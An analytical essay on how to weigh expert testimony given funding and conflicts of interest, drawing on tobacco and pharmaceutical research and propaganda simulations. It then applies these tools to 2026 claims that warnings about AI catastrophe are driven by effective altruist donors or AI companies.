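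Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Exxon's scientists now have such a record, but a reader deciding in 1980 whether to believe them could not yet have seen it.

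Goldman's list is hard for novices to use well because it takes some expertise to judge which credentials are relevant, whether a reply actually answers an objection, and which experts belong to the field. Novices can reduce the difficulty by giving more weight to signs they can judge with ordinary knowledge, such as an undisclosed payment or a failed prediction.

### Several voices, one sponsor

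A novice who sees many experts on one side will probably join them, but whether she should depends on how they reached their opinions. If she starts at even odds, three independent reports of "safe", each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, have a combined ratio of about 91 and should lower her belief in harm to about 1%. If two of the three experts merely repeated the first, the combined ratio is still 4.5, and her belief in harm should be about 18%.

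Goldman proves the point with a guru and his followers. Let X be the first expert and Y the second, and let H be the claim that both of them accept. The ratio for their agreement is

[P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not H)]

A blind follower accepts whatever X accepts, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, the bracket equals 1, and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Agreement adds weight only if Y might have noticed an error that X missed, for example by doing his own experiment or by looking for faults in X's reasons.

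On one interpretation of *Laboratory Life*, which Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, scientists reach their beliefs entirely by negotiating with one another, and nature plays no part. If this extreme constructivism were right, a second scientist would be just as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. By the formula, agreement among any number of scientists would then give ordinary readers no more evidence than one scientist's opinion.

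Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies Goldman's general principle that experts who are not independent add nothing. He thinks the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. The principle might fail when a novice doesn't know whether a guru is any good, but a sensible person has looked at several gurus and picked this one. That choice gives the novice some evidence about the guru.

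Hearing several experts agree tells a reader much less when a sponsor chose them. Suppose 1,000 scientists study a harmful product and 2% of them sincerely believe it is safe. The manufacturer can find three of those 20 and pay for their travel, books and television appearances. The three may never have met, and may have formed their opinions long before anyone paid them, as Little and Peter Berger did. But the manufacturer could have found three such people whether or not the product was safe, so hearing from all three should hardly change the reader's mind, and she can reach that conclusion without accusing any of them of lying.

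Readers of *Circulation* were in this position when they saw three letters attacking Stanton Glantz's work, and could not have known that the same interested party was behind all three.

### Four tests

The likelihood ratio suggests four questions that a reader can ask without inventing any probabilities.

1. Does the claim rest on the source's word or on evidence others can check? The ratios in the table measure how far to trust a person's report. If he publishes his measurements and other people repeat the calculation, their results replace his word. A reader who can't follow the calculation should ask whether competent people have had the chance to find a mistake, preferably people who would have liked to find one.
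2. Would the source have said it even if it were false? This asks about the bottom of the ratio. Goldman's example is an expert witness who regularly testifies for the defence, and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony in the present trial. A contract that lets the sponsor block publication is evidence of the same kind, and so is a habit of finding fatal flaws in whatever science supports regulation.
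3. Do sources without the interest agree? Here the reader should count separate routes to the conclusion, not names. People with the opposite interest are especially useful, because a mistake that suits one side is unlikely to suit the other.
4. Do private records contradict the public statement? A memo to a manager shows what someone says when there is no public to reassure. If it contradicts the company's advertisements, it shows that the company would say "safe" even when its own experts thought otherwise, and the advertisements are then worth almost nothing. A lack of contradictions means little unless somebody has been able to search the files.

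The tests apply equally to people who turned out to be right. The American Cancer Society raised money by warning about cancer, so a sceptic in 1954 could fairly have wondered whether it would admit that cigarettes were harmless. But researchers abroad who did not depend on its donations had found the same link, and the sceptic could have settled his doubt by reading the published patient studies.

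Private records usually matter most when a claim rests on somebody's word. The cigarette companies' files showed that the companies' public assurances could not be trusted. They added little to the medical evidence, because a memo that only summarises published papers gives no independent support, like a follower in Goldman's argument who only repeats an expert's view.

### What a bad origin cannot spoil

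Edward Wegman's intuition about how climate scientists review one another, which he shared with Congress, was testimony, so his experience, friends and motives were all relevant to it. They were irrelevant to his statistical criticism of the hockey stick graph, because that was an argument other people could check.

Data, like arguments, can be judged apart from their source once other people can check them. Scribbr's *What Is the Genetic Fallacy?* gives the example of someone who rejects smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one first. Franz Hermann Müller's study of lung cancer patients also came out of Nazi Germany. A reader in 1939 would have been right to distrust a medical announcement by that government, and perhaps to be wary of Müller's figures too. Once researchers elsewhere had confirmed the link, rejecting it because of where Müller worked would have been a genetic fallacy.

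Accurate data can mislead if somebody has chosen what to include. Klement illustrates the general problem with a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. We infer that he will buy something, until we learn that he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Our earlier information was true but incomplete. The Logic of Science's *The genetic fallacy* describes a more familiar case, in which opponents of vaccination poll one another and collect stories of children who developed autism after a vaccine. Each story may be accurate, but the collection leaves out the vaccinated children who did not develop autism and the unvaccinated ones who did.

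Suppose a manufacturer pays for 20 honest studies, each as reliable as the independent scientist in the table, and publishes only four, all of which found the product safe. A reader who starts with a 50% belief in harm and thinks these are the only studies will multiply four likelihood ratios of 4.5, get about 410, and conclude that the chance of harm is about a quarter of 1%. But at least four of the 20 studies would find the product safe about 59% of the time if it were harmful, and almost always if it were safe. The true ratio is therefore about 1.7, and the reader's belief in harm should fall only to 37%. With 40 studies, the manufacturer could find four favourable ones 97% of the time even for a harmful product, so publishing them would provide almost no evidence of safety.

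Anyone could check the four published studies line by line and find nothing wrong with them, so it also matters whether others can check any unpublished studies. The source matters again here because a sponsor's interest is a reason to suspect that something is missing. That interest doesn't reveal what any missing studies found, and the manufacturer may have published everything it had. The reader can ask for a full list of the studies, or compare the published four with research that the manufacturer did not pay for.

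## How much does funding bias research, and how do audiences react when it is exposed?

The manufacturer who paid for 20 studies and published four was a made-up example, but researchers have measured how much real sponsors bias the evidence. The most extreme figures come from tobacco research.

### Measuring the funding effect

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) compared 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so reviewers writing at the same time had much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed.

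Among reviews of passive smoking, 94% of those by authors with tobacco ties found it not harmful, compared with 13% of those by other authors. That verdict was about seven times as common among authors with ties, which is a very large difference. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they were 88 times more likely to reach it, but this misreads a ratio of odds. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, which gives a ratio of 94, or 88 after adjustments. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

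Passive smoking does cause disease, so these percentages also estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a source will call a harmful product safe. That chance was 94% for reviewers with tobacco ties, so their reassurance was almost no evidence of safety to a reader who knew about the ties. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 29 changed their minds for money and how many the industry chose because they already doubted the danger.

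Drug company funding has a much smaller effect. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they combined 75 studies that compared sponsored research with other research and together covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, an earlier version of the review also found sponsored studies less likely to report harms, but the 2017 figures on harms were too imprecise to confirm this.

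Lundh and colleagues also checked for the usual weaknesses of a trial, such as failing to assign patients at random. The sponsored studies were no worse on most of these points, and better at preventing patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving the drug. So the kinds of careless or crooked methods that reviewers normally look for don't seem to be the explanation.

A newer estimate comes from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which reports that 92.1% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1% of those funded partly by industry. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, so it can't show how their results would differ. Some of the sponsors' success also has an innocent explanation, since companies usually pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in smaller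 ones.

### How honest studies can mislead

A sponsor can influence research without asking anyone to cheat. It can choose the question, as the cigarette companies did when they supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute. Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which gave the companies something other than cigarettes to blame. A sponsor can also favour a design that is likely to make its product look good. Or it can leave unwelcome results unpublished, which many researchers don't consider especially unethical.

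*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates the choice of study design with drugs that suppress an irregular heartbeat. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that suppressing it would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular. Their method took days or weeks instead of years, cost far less and made the drugs look good.

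The drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. They convened a conference on how the American regulator should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were also using the heartbeat measure. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

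Morganroth had recommended the same method before he worked with the companies, so an investigator would not have found a point at which he changed his view for money. Many industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Asking whether researchers without industry funding agreed would not have protected patients either, because by then they had picked up the method from their funded colleagues.

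Holman and Bruner simulated a field of 20 researchers to see whether selection alone could have this effect. The researchers choose between a drug that succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the drug look better or worse than it is, but all of them report honestly and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Companies fund anyone whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points, and the money pays for extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from someone still in the field, most often from those who run the most trials.

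In Holman and Bruner's model, the more money companies gave, the less often the research community settled on the right answer. The effect disappeared when all researchers used the same method, because the companies then had no basis for choosing among them. An independent funder could make matters worse by rewarding the most productive researchers, since some were productive because a company had paid for their trials, and the funder would then give them even more money. Holman and Bruner propose ignoring company-funded work when judging who deserves a grant.

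This is a model in which companies can see exactly which methods will favour them, but it plausibly describes what could happen in any field that depends heavily on corporate money, including AI research.

### A propagandist who never lies

The companies in Holman and Bruner's model have to pay scientists. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a simulation to study what a propagandist could achieve just by passing on other people's genuine results, which they call selective sharing.

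1. Scientists compare an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one. The new one succeeds 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In every round, those who think it is probably better try it on, say, ten patients and share the results with colleagues. The others use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing new.
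3. Anyone who sees a result updates by Bayes' rule. Each success with the new treatment multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number.
4. Policy makers run no trials. They start out doubtful, with less than 50% confidence in the new treatment, and hear results from some of the scientists.
5. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results. In every round he sends the policy makers only the trials in which the new treatment failed more often than it succeeded.

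Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. About 26% of such small trials will make it look worse than the old one by chance, so the propagandist can expect to find about five. A policy maker who is 25% confident in the new treatment hears from five scientists, who report 28 successes and 22 failures, which should raise her confidence to 53%. The propagandist then sends her his five trials that favored the old treatment, with 18 successes and 32 failures in total, and her confidence falls to 6%. If she had seen all 20 trials, with 110 successes in 200 patients, it would have risen to 95%.

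In many of the simulations, the scientists became convinced that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, and when the difference between the treatments was larger or the trials were bigger, because the propagandist then had fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients in each trial, about 13% of trials would make the new treatment look worse, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. But adding scientists to the field often didn't help policy makers who still listened to the same number, because the extra trials gave the propagandist more to choose from.

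Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist pay for trials and publish only the ones that favoured him. He did best by making each trial as small as possible. If he can afford 1,000 patients, he can run 1,000 trials with one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment fails. Paying for research was often less effective than sharing other people's, and in real life somebody may also notice who paid.

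Passive smoking was a good subject for propagandists because its effect on any one person is small. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (Law, 1993) put the lung cancer risk at about that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) describes how *The Times* reported a new study under a headline announcing "no significant danger" and said that it involved more than 12,000 people. The study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, and its results were compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to more than a doubling. Britain's Tobacco Advisory Council, which the industry funded, was exploiting the report within three days.

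That example fits the model imperfectly, because the study's first author, P. N. Lee, had links with the industry himself. Law complained that Lee's later book on the subject did not mention his work as a tobacco consultant.

A well-meaning journalist can have a similar effect. In another version of the model, policy makers get all their information from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. They still move towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist picked two results at random. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in roughly this way.

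The policy makers in these simulations naively treat the propagandist's reports like anyone else's. They may also count an unlucky trial twice, once when the scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern. Weatherall and colleagues admit that a model can't prove the cigarette companies misled the public in this way, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for evidence that the companies tried to.

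Exposing the propagandist would help the policy maker in the example, because once she knew that he was choosing which trials to show her, she could ask to see the other 15.

### What people do when they learn about a conflict of interest

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston et al., 2018), psychologists led by Ralph Barnes tested how people react to this kind of exposure. They gave participants scientific claims on unfamiliar subjects. In one, a Dr Martinez of the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants read only the claim, and others also read one sentence attacking the study or the scientist. Everyone then rated their attitude to the truth of the claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers first tested 439 students, then repeated the experiment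 with 199 American adults. The figures show how far each attack moved the average rating against the claim.

| What participants read about the scientist or study | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
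| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The differences among the first four attacks were not statistically significant, and the last two had no significant effect. Contrary to what the researchers expected, criticism of the data did not do more damage than a conflict of interest.

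The participants' reaction may have been reasonable. They knew nothing about foot powder except what Dr Martinez said, so they had good reason to care that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. The size of the shift may also have been about right. Before any attack, the average rating of one of the claims was 3.03, slightly on the favourable side of the 3.5 midpoint. A shift of 0.59 or 0.83 would take it to about 3.6 or 3.9, still close to the midpoint. If the other claims started with similar ratings, people who learned of a conflict of interest mostly became undecided again, which is where discounting a source should leave them.

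But the overall pattern is harder to defend. A study that didn't compare users of the powder with non-users provides almost no evidence about cancer, whoever paid for it, while a consultant's study may be good. A reader who marks both down equally is either too hard on the consultant or too easy on the bad study. Participants also ignored the charge of sloppiness, although it too is a reason to doubt a scientist's claims. They seem to have cared more about Dr Martinez's honesty than his competence.

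There are several reasons for caution about these results. Some participants may not have understood the criticisms of method, though the researchers explicitly called them flaws. The scale measured attitudes, not behaviour, although in the same group's earlier experiments such ratings had matched people's choice between two drugs. Participants also had only one scientist's claim to go on, and might have cared much less about Dr Martinez's consultancy if several independent researchers had said the same thing.

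### Warning people about the tobacco strategy

People usually learn about a sponsor after hearing its message. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested explaining the method used to mislead people beforehand. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People see a weakened form of a misleading argument, along with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

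In one experiment, 714 Americans estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%. People who read nothing beforehand estimated 68.9% on average. Those who read a mock news article that gave contrarians as much space as climate scientists estimated 63.5%. Another group first read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, then read the same article, and estimated 70.0%.

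The warning therefore undid the damage but had little further effect. Telling people about the 97% agreement before they read the article raised their average estimate of the agreement to 86.1%, and adding the warning gave an average of 83.9%. These estimates were high partly because the researchers had already told participants the answer. Neither the information nor the warning significantly affected whether people accepted that humans are causing global warming. The warning did lower trust in contrarian scientists, from 3.38 to 3.20 on a five-point scale.

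The second experiment, with 392 people, used a real petition in which more than 31,000 Americans with science degrees reject the idea that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. Over 99% of them have no expertise in climate science. The warning showed an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for Lucky Strike, and explained how advertisers use people who look like experts but aren't. It didn't mention the petition. Among people who had not read the warning, the petition made supporters of free markets more doubtful about climate change and opponents less doubtful. Among people who had read it, the petition did not widen the gap between the two groups. Averaged over everyone, the warning had no significant effect.

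*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports a similar experiment, in which the petition largely cancelled the benefit of telling people that climate scientists agree. A warning preserved up to two-thirds of that benefit. It is less clear how long such protection lasts. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of the research, notes that experimenters usually present the misleading message immediately after the warning and that evidence of longer effects is limited. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes the effects as fairly stable but also reports recent doubts about how well warnings and labels protect people.

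### Exposure works on sound claims too

The participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiments could not check whether Dr Martinez was really a consultant, or whether his claim about foot powder was true. One unsupported sentence saying he was a consultant was enough to lower their belief in the claim, and it would have done so even if the claim were true. This gives anyone who wants to discredit a sound finding an easy way to do it. Philip Morris's plan to attack the integrity of researchers such as Stanton Glantz made sense for this reason, since it could work where attacking their data was difficult. Barnes and colleagues mention that 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of conflicts of interest. Lundh and colleagues' review suggests that medicine does have many, which makes the claim more persuasive but does not make vaccines less safe.

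Editors also have to decide how to react to a sponsor. In *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (2018), Iso, Matsuo and colleagues announced that their journal would no longer consider research funded by the tobacco industry. They based the decision on their association's duty to prevent deaths from smoking, not on a claim that all such research is false. The policy denies the companies a respectable outlet but would exclude an accurate study along with a misleading one. Mervyn Susser sent a tobacco-funded critique of Glantz's work to reviewers, which took more effort but let his readers learn what was wrong with the critique.

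Warnings about the tobacco strategy may have the same weakness. Cook and colleagues tested them only against misleading messages, so they could not tell whether people had learned to recognise false experts or had become more suspicious of experts in general. To find out, they would have needed to show some participants a genuine statement by climate scientists after the warning. In their second experiment, one group read the warning but not the petition. This group estimated scientific agreement at 50.4%, compared with 54.5% among those who read nothing. The gap may be due to chance, but a warning that only helped people recognise false experts should not have lowered the estimate.

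## What are the arguments from origin against those who warn of AI catastrophe?

Critics trace the warnings about AI to charitable donors who fear the technology, companies that sell it, or a family of ideas about humanity's future. They give a different account of what the warners want in each case, and the accounts don't fit together well.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, argued on X that "propaganda money" from effective altruist donors had made Americans distrust AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. His claim about the money relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She had listed hundreds of groups and traced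 much of their funding to a few rich people, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count these donors had spent more than $1 billion.

The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. An American who fears for her job or resents a new data centre would also tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good, and EA donors are better known for publicising other dangers. To make his case, Sacks would need to show that American opinion changed when the spending did.

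Sacks used the phrase again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that one of its under-secretaries called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". A memo about EA then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the memo's author is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. News reports have called it a White House memo.

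The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without connecting any of them to Amodei, who says he is not a member of the movement. These topics help a conservative reader decide whom to dislike, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system might escape control.

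Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety turns into law. The campaign doesn't seem to have worked quickly. They cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and write that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began. In the foot powder experiment, one sentence about a scientist's money changed people's minds, but those participants had no other information to judge by, whereas Americans in 2026 had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

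David Wojick applies to AI the old charge that climate scientists follow the grants. He is a senior adviser to CFACT, an American group that has long disputed the dangers of global warming, and he writes that raising an alarm to raise money is a familiar pattern in the environmental movement. The charge failed against climate scientists because researchers with other funders found the same warming. That doesn't settle whether it fails against those who warn about AI, and dismissing Wojick because CFACT was wrong about the climate would be committing the genetic fallacy. But because he finds the same fault in each new warning, his complaint is a poor guide to which warnings are false.

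The left makes this kind of argument too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of claiming to care about distant strangers while giving more and more of their money to one another. This complaint about their spending could be fair even if AI were as dangerous as they think.

### What the funder's own figures show

Wojick took his figure for the 36 groups, almost half a billion dollars, from AI Panic, so the sums in his article and in Sacks's posts come from the same researcher's work. But Coefficient Giving also publishes its own figures. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grants says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people. The total for 2026 was on course to pass $1 billion.

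The first two years alone come to $519 million, so Wojick's figure is easy to believe, although yearly totals can't confirm what each of the 36 groups received. In 2025 Sacks was struck by a total of a billion dollars, which Weiss-Blatt had reached by adding up several donors' giving. One funder now expects to commit about that much in a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants, gives an independent count for 2025 of about $400 million in 226 grants, based on the public records of two Coefficient funds. This is slightly higher than Coefficient's own total, perhaps because Coefficient's covers only certain kinds of AI work. The bulletin also notes that some grants are not public.

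These figures weaken Zachary Robinson's defence that global health gets much more of the movement's money than AI. Coefficient gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so AI safety took about a third. It expects to give about $2 billion in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and AI safety's share would then be about half. Robinson was talking about the whole movement and past years, and may be right about both, but the balance at the largest funder of AI safety has changed.

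It is less clear that the money pays for propaganda. The largest grants that Coefficient Giving describes went to research: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and $68 million to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient chose these grants to show its best work, so they may not be typical, and it has also hired someone to lead its policy work in Washington. Tallinn is more openly political. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, he wants speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025, a tenth of Coefficient's total.

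The critics have a stronger case when they call the field top-down. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety research groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". His colleagues consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist, and they encourage existing ones to ask for more money. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, companies changed what a whole field believed just by paying researchers whose methods already suited them. Donors who are worried about AI could do the same without meaning to. The number of worried people working at AI safety organisations is therefore poor evidence that the danger is serious, because worried donors pay for the jobs and worried people apply for them.

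### From ties to a plot

A funding record shows who paid whom. The maps of autumn 2026 were meant to show that the people involved were acting together, and The Stanford Review's writers got from one to the other in four steps:

1. They began with organisations that had played a part in the summer's events. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI had supported the employees' open letter, and METR and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.
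2. They looked up the founders, staff and donors of each.
3. They counted a tie to EA wherever they found a grant from an EA donor, a past job at an EA organisation, an account on the EA forum, or a friendship or romance with an effective altruist.
4. They found ties at all four, noticed how closely one event had followed another, and inferred a "premeditated effort".

The third step makes the result almost certain in advance. One of the ties they counted runs through the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress and so is an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown. Coefficient also supplied roughly 70% of the money in the funder bulletin's table for 2025, so most organisations in the field are probably one or two links from an EA donor.

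If 80% of AI safety organisations had at least one such tie, the chance that four would all show one without a plot is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If effective altruists had planned everything, the chance would be close to 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.41, or about 2.4, which is weak evidence for a plot. If the definition of a tie is loose enough to cover 95% of organisations, the ratio falls to about 1.2. These percentages are invented, but the writers could have found a real figure by checking AI safety groups that took no part in the events. Like Edward Wegman, who started his map with Michael Mann, they looked only at the people they suspected.

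They do have some direct evidence. Three accounts, including that of a lawyer at Encode AI, shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, so their owners presumably knew it was coming, as the *Wall Street Journal* did. The writers also mention that the two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July had taken donations from Anthropic, but that is evidence of corporate influence, and it supports a claim about EA only if Anthropic's money counts as EA's.

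OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves, so campaigners did not invent it. The disclosure came five weeks before METR and Redwood published their investigation, and OpenAI had brought the investigators in. Readers may still want to examine the investigation with some care, because Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November.

DataRepublican's announcement of a larger map is harder to test because it treats the warners' answers as symptoms of their philosophy. It lists common objections, such as that the funding is circular or that the fears are hysterical, and explains why effective altruists' philosophy makes them immune to each. There is some support for its description of how effective altruists reason. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took an interest in AI about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome",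 so at least one major donor did start from a small chance of an enormous loss. But Berger also says that what his colleagues predicted is now happening. That is a claim about AI, not ethics, and anyone can check it by comparing the predictions with events.

The maps leave out a better argument, which is that effective altruists are much alike. Forlini and Nolan cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members were left-leaning, 75% were white and 69% were male, with an average age of 32. On Naomi Oreskes's account of why science deserves trust, a community this uniform is likely to share assumptions that nobody inside it notices. That is a reason to want other kinds of people to examine AI risk, whether or not effective altruists date each other.

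### Danger as a sales pitch

The corporate version of the argument says that executives warn of catastrophe because it is profitable. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, begins with the cigarette companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel. Kayser-Bril says that experts for Meta and YouTube called for more research, as the cigarette companies had, in a recent lawsuit about addictive design. In his view, AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous harms that haven't happened, so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small.

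Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events. Neither an American government document of 2016 nor a European one of 2021 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause in the development of new language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a second open letter's warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later tried to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned this.

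Some details complicate this sequence. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Musk had signed it, and he founded an AI company the same year, which does look bad. A nonprofit published the second letter, and many academics signed it alongside the executives. The European Union went on to adopt the AI Act in 2024, which imposes duties on uses such as hiring and policing and extra duties on the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril thanks Robert Proctor for his help, but Proctor's case against the cigarette makers rested on their own files, and Kayser-Bril cites no comparable evidence from the AI companies.

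Philip Ball, a science writer, argues in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of the debate, though his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He writes that the companies have spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Reporters therefore accepted Coxon's warning, and a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, without asking where such claims come from.

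Ball has a good reason to discount these claims. People who train language models know how the models work, but the chance of extinction also depends on governments, armies, laws and factories. An engineer's credentials don't cover those subjects, just as a famous geneticist's credentials did not cover the epidemiology of smoking. The same objection applies to an engineer who puts the chance at zero.

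The most popular theory about commercial motives is regulatory capture, in which companies seek rules that shut out their rivals. The American broadcaster Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic, which is spending heavily on chips before its stock market listing, wants Washington to freeze its competitors before Meta's free models catch up. Whether this is true depends on the rules Anthropic asks for. An expensive licence for every developer would favour large firms, but a limit on the most advanced systems would bind Anthropic and OpenAI first.

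Even proving regulatory capture would reveal little about how dangerous AI is. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that the big American meatpackers had welcomed federal inspection in 1906, partly because it was harder on small competitors, but the meat was filthy whatever their motives.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms can be tested by experiment. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect existing technology. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. People read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made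 people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the immediate harms, which already worried them more.

This is good evidence that members of the public can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril, whose argument is mostly about politicians. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and hours it spends on extinction can't go to biased hiring software. To test whether one topic has displaced the other, somebody would have to count the hearings, bills and newspaper articles on each from before and after 2023.

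### Warnings older than the companies

Scott Alexander answers the corporate version of the argument by pointing to when the warnings began. His post on Astral Codex Ten shows that in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he was debating how to prevent an AI catastrophe with opponents including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the danger. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and then gave $10 million for research on its safety. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and asked governments to regulate it.

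These dates rule out the simplest story, that the companies made up the danger to sell their products. They are less conclusive about Altman, because a warning about reckless developers is also a good way to raise money for a careful one. An old, sincere belief can also become useful later. Profit can't explain why Amodei holds his opinion, but it might affect how forcefully he repeats it in the months before a stock market listing.

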